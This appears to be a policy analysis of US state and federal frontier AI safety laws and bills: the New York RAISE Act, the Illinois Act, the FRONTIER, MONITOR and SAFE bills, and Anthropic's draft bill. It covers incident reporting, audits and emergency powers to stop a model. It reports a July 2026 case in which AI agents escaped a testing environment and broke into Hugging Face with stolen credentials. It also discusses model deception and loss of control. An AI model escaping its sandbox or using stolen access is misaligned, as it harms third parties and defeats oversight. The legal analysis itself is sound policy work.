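The New York legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version had both a compute threshold and a spending test, and covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. It would also have prohibited developers from releasing models that they themselves had found to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million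 for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after agreeing with legislators to change it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article and replaced it, so many 2025 summaries of the RAISE Act describe a version that will never apply.

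| | RAISE Act, 2025 version | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money test | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | Same as amended RAISE Act |
| Severe harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same as amended RAISE Act |
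| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes, if the developer finds an unreasonable risk | No | No |
| Independent audit | Removed before signing | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |

The amended Act sorts developers into the same two tiers as California's law. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including those used in later fine-tuning. Including integer (whole-number) operations prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by using a different kind of arithmetic. A large frontier developer also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison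 Chart* (2026), from the privacy non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, describes this scope as identical to that of California's law, apart from a few extra qualifiers.

Replacing the spending test with a revenue test changes which developers have the heavier duties. Spending on compute suggests that a company is building a powerful model, while revenue mostly shows that it can afford to comply. Some AI start-ups raise billions of dollars before they sell much. A start-up that spent $1 billion on training would have met the spending test in the 2025 version. Under the amended Act, it stays in the lighter tier until its revenue exceeds $500 million in a calendar year, however capable its model is.

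The amendments weakened the bill, though less than one might think from the list of cuts. The deleted release ban depended on the developer's own judgement that its model was too dangerous, and a company that believed this would have had good reasons to hold the model back anyway. The tenfold cut in penalties is a more serious loss. The amendments also strengthened the bill by halving the number of casualties that counts as severe and creating a state office with power to write further rules.

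### More than 50 people or more than $1 billion

Nearly every duty in the two laws refers to "catastrophic risk", which both define as California does. New York's law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people", or in "more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition.

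The definition counts serious injuries equally with deaths toward its threshold of more than 50 people, so 51 serious injuries would be enough even if everyone survived. All the harm must come from a single incident, so ten separate incidents that killed ten people each would not meet the definition. A fall in a company's share price would not meet it either, because both laws exclude lost equity value from property damage. Accounts of these laws often shorten the definition to "50 deaths", which omits both serious injuries and the single-incident requirement.

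As in California, the model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the last case, the conduct must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

The laws treat a model's conduct as if a human had committed it because criminal law is about people. Theft, for example, usually requires an intention to steal, and nobody has settled whether a model can have one. The laws avoid that question, so an AI agent that empties bank accounts on its own initiative falls within the definition if the losses are large enough.

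The oversight condition also excludes some attacks that a human supervises. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital network, approves each step, and causes $2 billion in damage. Unless the model also escaped someone's control, the attack falls outside the definition, because a human supervised the conduct throughout and hacking is not one of the listed weapons. If the criminal instead gives an agent the same goal and leaves it to work alone, the attack probably falls within the definition. Neither law defines "meaningful", so it is unclear how much the criminal would have to supervise the agent for the attack to be excluded.

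The condition seems too narrow if the aim is to make developers test for dangerous hacking ability. A developer's safeguards matter whether or not a person approves each step, and victims are no better off when a human is watching. There is a case for covering only autonomous conduct, since it is the newer problem and existing criminal law can deal with a person who approves each step.

Both laws' definitions of catastrophic risk also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government and risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a chemistry textbook.

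### What developers must do in New York

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe in detail how the company handles ten matters, such as the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of internal deployment, including a model getting around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

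The Act makes a company's own commitments enforceable, because failing to comply with its framework is a violation. It doesn't set the thresholds or prescribe the safeguards. A company that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore drop an inconvenient commitment, explain why, and then be bound only by the weaker version. The main deterrent is embarrassment, which may have some effect when competitors, journalists and the attorney general all read what the company publishes.

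New York's RAISE Act imposes the same duties on frameworks and model reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must also state in their model reports to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are also violations, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

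New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company might argue that the "or" lets it wait for its own determination. Illinois removed this ambiguity by keeping only the reasonable-belief test. New York and Illinois both keep California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger.

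Both laws list the same reportable incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and death or injury resulting from theft of model weights or from loss of control. As in California, the list also includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

An incident from July 2026 shows how much this list can miss. On 16 July, Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its own AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken in with stolen credentials. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) says that the agents' actions would probably have been criminal if a human had done them, which is almost the test in the statutes. But nothing in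 that account suggests injuries or damage near a billion dollars, so the incident would be reportable only as deception of the developer. OpenAI could dispute whether escaping a test environment involved deception, or whether the test was meant to provoke such behaviour. A law meant to give the state early warning ought to cover a case like this clearly. The New York office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and a good first addition would be one that covers such incidents.

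### The New York office and its register

The amendments moved day-to-day oversight from the attorney general to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. DIGIT receives incident reports. Large developers also send it summaries of the risks from their internal deployments, by default every three months. The reports and summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From January 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, so the public may wait a year after the law takes effect to learn anything about them from the state.

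On 21 September 2026, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of DIGIT, New York's new AI oversight office: Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). At the same event, she said the state could look into further safeguards, such as an AI "kill switch". That idea had seemed abandoned in June, when CSIS found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

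DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, before the law took effect, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A company files a disclosure statement with its names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns, or owned in the past five years, 5 per cent or more of it. The statement is valid for two years unless something material changes. DIGIT publishes the list of registered companies and divides the cost of running the office among them.

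The Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This requirement is closer to business registration than to a licence, because the Act gives DIGIT no grounds for refusing a company that files a complete statement and pays its share. A company that fails to register faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the assessments it owes.

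The attorney general enforces the main duties in court. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.03 per cent of that revenue, while the EU can fine up to 3 per cent. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the risk of a public lawsuit probably matters more than the money. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to bring such cases, and EconoTimes reported that hiring was under way.

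The penalty clause in New York's Act applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also publish model reports and report incidents, but the Act sets no fine if they don't. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would therefore have duties that the state can't easily enforce, and Illinois has the same gap.

According to Spangler, James's office has partly made up for the Act's lack of whistleblower protection by publicising a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development.

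### Illinois: the same template with additions

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine says it uses the same core template as the California and New York laws. The thresholds are again 10^26 operations for compute and $500 million in revenue for large developers. The framework covers the same ten matters, but in Illinois a company must describe how it "approaches" them, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

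In Illinois, developers report incidents to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. New York instead uses a financial regulator, which knows how to supervise wealthy companies with good lawyers. Since most of the work will be reading documents and asking developers difficult questions about them, New York's choice looks better suited to ordinary years. Illinois's choice looks better suited to a year with a major disaster, because an emergency agency knows how to respond to one.

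Incident reports, registration and whistleblower protection start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. The Act gives no later date for model reports, in which large developers must summarise assessments made under their frameworks, so it apparently requires these summaries a year before it requires the frameworks. This should cause little trouble in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

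Illinois protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting a substantial danger or a violation, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and pass the reports to officers and directors each quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it.

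Penalties match New York's, and failing to have an audit is also a violation. Registration is annual, and the penalty for failing to file is again $1,000 a day.

### The audit that New York dropped

Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit, a requirement that New York's legislators dropped after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from transparency to verification. Under the other state laws, the public largely has to rely on a company's own statements that it follows its framework.

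The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but may not make the payment depend on the result.

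The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that covers the framework, the model reports and the ban on false statements. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The auditor must also describe the methods used, list the people involved and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

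The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or restricting notes. These rules are understandable for files that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but a developer could also use them to make a thorough audit very slow.

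Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The state can request access to the report, but only "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one, but the audit section gives it no right to do so. The developer therefore decides, within the permitted grounds for redaction, which of the auditor's findings its regulator can read.

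The Act also doesn't require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the company's framework is adequate. For example, a company's framework might commit it to adding safeguards only once a model can design a new pathogen without help. An expert might think this far too late, but the auditor can still report full compliance if the company has described its approach to each of the ten matters and done what it said.

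Critics could reasonably call the audit requirement an expensive way to check paperwork. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have spent decades developing for company accounts, but frontier AI safety has no standards as settled. Few firms are likely to have both the technical staff and no financial ties to the developers. The developer also chooses its auditor and can hire the same one every year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient even though no payment depends on the result.

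The audit still seems worth having. A framework is useful only if the company follows it, and outsiders have almost no way to find out whether it does, for instance whether a promised security measure exists. An auditor with access to internal files can check. The requirement to examine who has authority inside the company may be especially valuable, since a good policy is little use if the person in charge of it can't delay a launch. Giving the attorney general the full report would be a simple improvement.

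### States as trials

CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy", meaning that one state can try a policy while the others watch. It says the most demanding bills have failed, while the modest ones, which mirror what companies already did, have become law. It argues that Congress should learn from these attempts instead of treating them as an obstacle. Support also comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

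New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions and thresholds, but only Illinois requires an audit. Because both laws apply to the same companies, nobody will be able to measure the audit's effect by comparing audited developers with similar unaudited ones. A frontier developer will probably write one safety framework for the whole country, so if an Illinois audit makes it more careful, New York benefits as well.

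The states can still test whether the rules are workable. By 2029 it should be clear whether companies could find qualified auditors, how much they redacted, and whether a financial regulator or an emergency agency made better use of incident reports. Those answers would be useful to Congress, but none were available by early December 2026 because neither law had begun to apply.

### The patchwork and the December 2025 order

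The usual objection to state laws is that companies will face a patchwork of conflicting rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois Act adds to such a patchwork. The White House told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation, and that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy".

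The complaint that state laws create a patchwork of rules is weak for the frontier AI laws passed so far. The California, New York and Illinois laws share their main definitions, and a company can use much the same framework and model report in each state. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed New York's alignment with California for reducing the patchwork. The remaining differences mean extra registrations, a shorter reporting deadline and one annual audit, which companies with over $500 million in revenue can manage. Illinois also prevented a patchwork within the state by barring cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

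The conflict could become real later, because New York's office can add reporting requirements and other states are considering bills with different thresholds. Sharing information between states would reduce some of the duplication. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential safety reports to other states. This would help states without their own frontier law, but it would not by itself spare a developer from filing in each state that has one.

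The White House's point about who decides is harder to answer, because if a developer adopts the strictest state's rules everywhere, voters in the other states have had no say in them. Assessing a bioweapons risk may also require classified information, so it would be easier for a federal agency than for an office that made its first full-time hire in September. These are good reasons for Congress to pass a law, but much weaker reasons to remove the state laws before it does.

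The federal government has tried to block state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. That December President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reports that the order instructed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge any state law more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list problematic laws. The order also threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with AI laws. The White House said it would spare laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. Frontier safety laws don't obviously fit any of those categories.

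An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. The Associated Press reported that by mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of having sued a state or withheld money under the order. The threat doesn't seem to have discouraged states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, as the law firm Jones Walker points out, and states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them from Republicans. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously.

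Many state officials want a federal law, as long as it leaves them a role. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, including Kwame Raoul of Illinois, asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately and to preserve the states' ability to oversee it.

New York and Illinois have both prepared for a federal law. New York's office may accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. These clauses depend on Congress letting the state laws stand. A draft bill that two House members released in June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

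## The United States federal government: bills, orders and voluntary testing

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, report an incident or let anyone test its models. Developers cooperate with the federal government under voluntary agreements, and the government has otherwise relied on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Three proposals in Congress would create binding duties and let the government stop a dangerous model, but none had become law by early December 2026.

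### Testing before release, by agreement

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for the federal government. It assesses what a model can do and what that means for national security. According to CSIS, CAISI had agreements with five companies by June 2026 to evaluate their models before public release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, followed by Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

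The government review that the White House considered after the release of Mythos would have gone further. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would put models with major security implications through a process and release them to the public only "after they've been proven safe". The order President Trump issued in June was much milder and lets companies voluntarily give the government access to a model before release.

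The main advantage of voluntary testing is speed, since CAISI could sign agreements while Congress was still debating. Government testers may also know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company's staff don't. But a developer with something to hide can decline to take part, and one that takes part can still release its model after a bad result. Outsiders also can't tell how hard the tests are, because the June order keeps its benchmarking classified.

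The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If this is right, American developers already face something close to a licensing system, but with no statutory standard for approval, no deadline for the decision and no right of appeal.

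### The export control directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners and can apply to foreigners already in the United States. The directive came within a month of the administration telling developers that cooperation was voluntary. CSIS gives the date of the directive but no end date, and its study runs only to the end of June.

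Citizenship is a crude way to separate safe users from dangerous ones. Under the directive, an American criminal could keep using Mythos to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network, but a Canadian hospital could not use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own network. The directive makes more sense if the government mainly feared foreign intelligence services, though they could probably use an American's account.

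CSIS treats the episode as evidence that the administration's dislike of regulation reaches its limit when a model gains abilities that the voluntary arrangements were not designed for. The episode also shows that a government without a frontier AI statute can still act quickly and drastically, though it has no procedure made for the purpose. Congress had never decided how dangerous a model must be before the government restricts it, what evidence officials need, or when a restriction must end. A developer might reasonably prefer a strict law to this uncertainty. Governments whose citizens lost access had even less say than Anthropic did.

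### The September accord and its deadlines

The administration added to its voluntary measures on 29 September 2026, when it announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the announcement. Six companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among them.

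A White House task force oversees the accord. It had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the task force's chairs and the companies' leaders set deadlines for four central goals of the accord, which remains nonbinding. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and they set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

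Nominally, this gives the companies auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the Illinois Act specifies what an auditor must examine and report, and the state can fine a company that has no audit, whereas a company that misses the 31 December deadline will mainly suffer embarrassment. Four weeks is also very little time to find an auditor who understands frontier models and has no financial ties to the industry. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor and deciding later what the auditor may see.

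### The FRONTIER Act: who is covered

The most detailed of the three proposals began as a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It combined federal rules with a three-year ban on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

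Obernolte introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July with Trahan and four other sponsors. The six sponsors are evenly split between the parties. The House referred the bill to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte. The details below come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

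The bill keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier developer. It also has two higher tiers, each with a revenue test and a spending test. To enter a tier, a developer must meet both tests, which cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Model reports, incident reports |
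| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

This design largely fixes a weakness of the New York and Illinois laws, whose revenue test ignores how much a start-up spends. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up that had spent $1 billion would enter the large tier once its revenue over three years passed $50 million. But a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier even if it had spent $20 billion, whereas a test based on spending alone would put it in a higher tier.

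A less visible problem is that the bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when raising them, yet those advances let developers get the same abilities from less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a dangerous model someday needs only 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

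### What developers would disclose and who would check it

The FRONTIER Act's disclosure duties closely follow those of the states, with a few changes. As in Illinois, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if there is imminent danger. The state laws require developers to report loss of control over a model or theft of its weights only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would make either event reportable even if no one is hurt. OpenAI could have disputed whether the Hugging Face break-in in July was on the states' lists of reportable incidents, but it would have a much harder time arguing that it had not lost control of its agents.

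The definition of catastrophic risk keeps the state laws' thresholds for casualties and damage but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of dangers. An attack that a human supervises step by step could therefore count if the model supplied help that wasn't publicly available, although the state definitions mostly exclude such attacks.

Penalties would reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A developer that went a month without a required framework could owe $30 million, ten times New York's highest penalty for a repeated violation. Unlike New York's, these penalties would also apply to developers in the lowest tier.

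Large developers would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. The Under Secretary would apparently see more than Illinois officials do, because a developer that redacts a publication would have to send the Under Secretary the full version.

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence. It would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, which no auditor in Illinois has to do. Its work would cover internal deployment as well as public release, and it would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. It would have a strong reason to check carefully, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed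 to fix it.

The weak point is the verifier's standard, which accepts safeguards if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, each weighted by probability and size. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes, although few people would accept that gamble. The test would also tolerate more danger as models became more useful. It depends on estimating the probability of disasters that have never happened, and the developer would usually have the most data and the strongest interest in a low estimate.

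### MONITOR, SAFE and the power to stop a model

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in late 2026. In September, he had argued that placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies was one of the most promising ideas available (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft.

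| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | H.R. 9925 introduced in July, since revised | Introduced | Discussion draft |
| What it covers | Models above 10^26 operations, with added duties by revenue and spending | Advanced AI models | Frontier models |
| Who evaluates | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
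| Approval needed before release | No | Yes | No licence, but models must meet federal standards |
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | The government, including by withholding approval | Secretary of Commerce |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden in the July text, preserved in the revision | Preserved | Preserved |

The entries for the MONITOR and SAFE bills and the revised FRONTIER Act follow Hashim and colleagues, who consider SAFE the strongest of the three.

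A licensing system requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, while a power to block lets the developer release it unless the government acts first. The choice matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff, as a new one is likely to be. Delays would then hold back harmless models under a licensing system, as in MONITOR, or let dangerous ones through under a power to block, as in FRONTIER. SAFE is meant to avoid both mistakes by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal and external deployment. That seems the best answer to the problem that developers hold most of the evidence, provided the government can hire enough evaluators and they don't start to think like the companies' employees.

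Unlike the other two, SAFE would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing frontier models, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this is enough to ban AI research in which models design their successors without people. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so a company like Hugging Face might recover its losses without waiting for a regulator to act.

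The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most carefully described emergency power. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is present or impending. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

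This would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Under this rule, the government could not have used an export control directive against Mythos for that reason, although it might have claimed a different one, such as espionage. Developers would gain time limits and a hearing, and the government's power would extend to American users too.

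These bills would all take effect slowly. Hashim and colleagues call timing SAFE's biggest problem, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the emergency power would begin almost at once. The July FRONTIER Act isn't much faster. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one was licensed. If Congress had passed the act on the day Obernolte introduced it and the Commerce Department had met its deadline, assessments might have begun in early 2028.

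### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October 2026. The company confirmed the draft and said it contained "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

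The figures come from California's law, which uses them to help determine which risks a company must write about. A mistake there leads to some unnecessary paperwork. Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may act at all, so a mistake could leave it unable to act as a disaster develops.

Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, but the draft has no figure for probability. It relies on the word "imminent", which is about timing. A model with a 90 per cent chance of seriously injuring 60 people next week has an expected toll of 54. A model with a 1 per cent chance of helping someone kill a million people within the next five years has an expected toll of 10,000, about 185 times higher. The government could probably block the first model, but a court might well refuse to block the second.

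There is still a case for the word "imminent". Judges have long experience of deciding whether a danger is imminent, whereas nobody can confidently measure a 1 per cent chance of an unprecedented attack. And if a government could block any model because of a small estimated probability, it could block almost all of them.

The FRONTIER Act's threshold for emergency orders is nearly the same as the one in Anthropic's draft. The casualty and damage figures match, but the Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it requires the risk to be present or impending. The main difference is that the Act lets the Secretary stop a model and defend the decision afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model stays in use while the government makes its case. The Act's sequence is better if the danger is imminent.

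In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The June directive supports his claim, because it took effect without the government first winning a case in court. Because the directive targeted Anthropic's models, the company might want a judge involved. That aim is legitimate, but a hearing soon after the order would also serve it.

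Other objections concerned the evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but would not be licensed. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. According to Stanciuc, Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price.

Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, so a slow evaluation would delay the warning.

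Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the core subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, while leaving child safety and civil rights laws alone. Within days Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording. Anthropic did not address the critics' other objections, which were to the court procedure and the unlicensed evaluators.

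### After the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and take over on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so the sponsors of H.R. 9925 and the MONITOR Act will have to reintroduce them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

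The new majority has other texts to choose from besides the three main proposals. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published a framework for catastrophic AI risks and that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers. President Trump would have to sign any bill unless two thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto, so a law will almost certainly need Republican support. SAFE has one Republican sponsor. The revised FRONTIER Act has lost Obernolte's support, though Trahan says they are still talking.

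State laws may be the hardest part of the negotiation. As recently as September, a draft by Senate negotiators combined a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This was the usual bargain, in which companies would accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte promoted the July bill partly as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. But all three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place, which removes the main thing Republicans and the industry stood to gain from a deal. The sponsors may have to restore some of the override to get a president's signature.

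## The United Kingdom: testing by agreement and the debate over a statute

Like the US federal government, the United Kingdom tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. A well-regarded public body, the AI Security Institute, does the testing, but the country has no statute on frontier AI. In the autumn of 2026 the government added a clause on AI to a cyber security bill already before Parliament, and a committee of MPs asked for much more. The business secretary then rejected compulsory testing.

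### What the institute does

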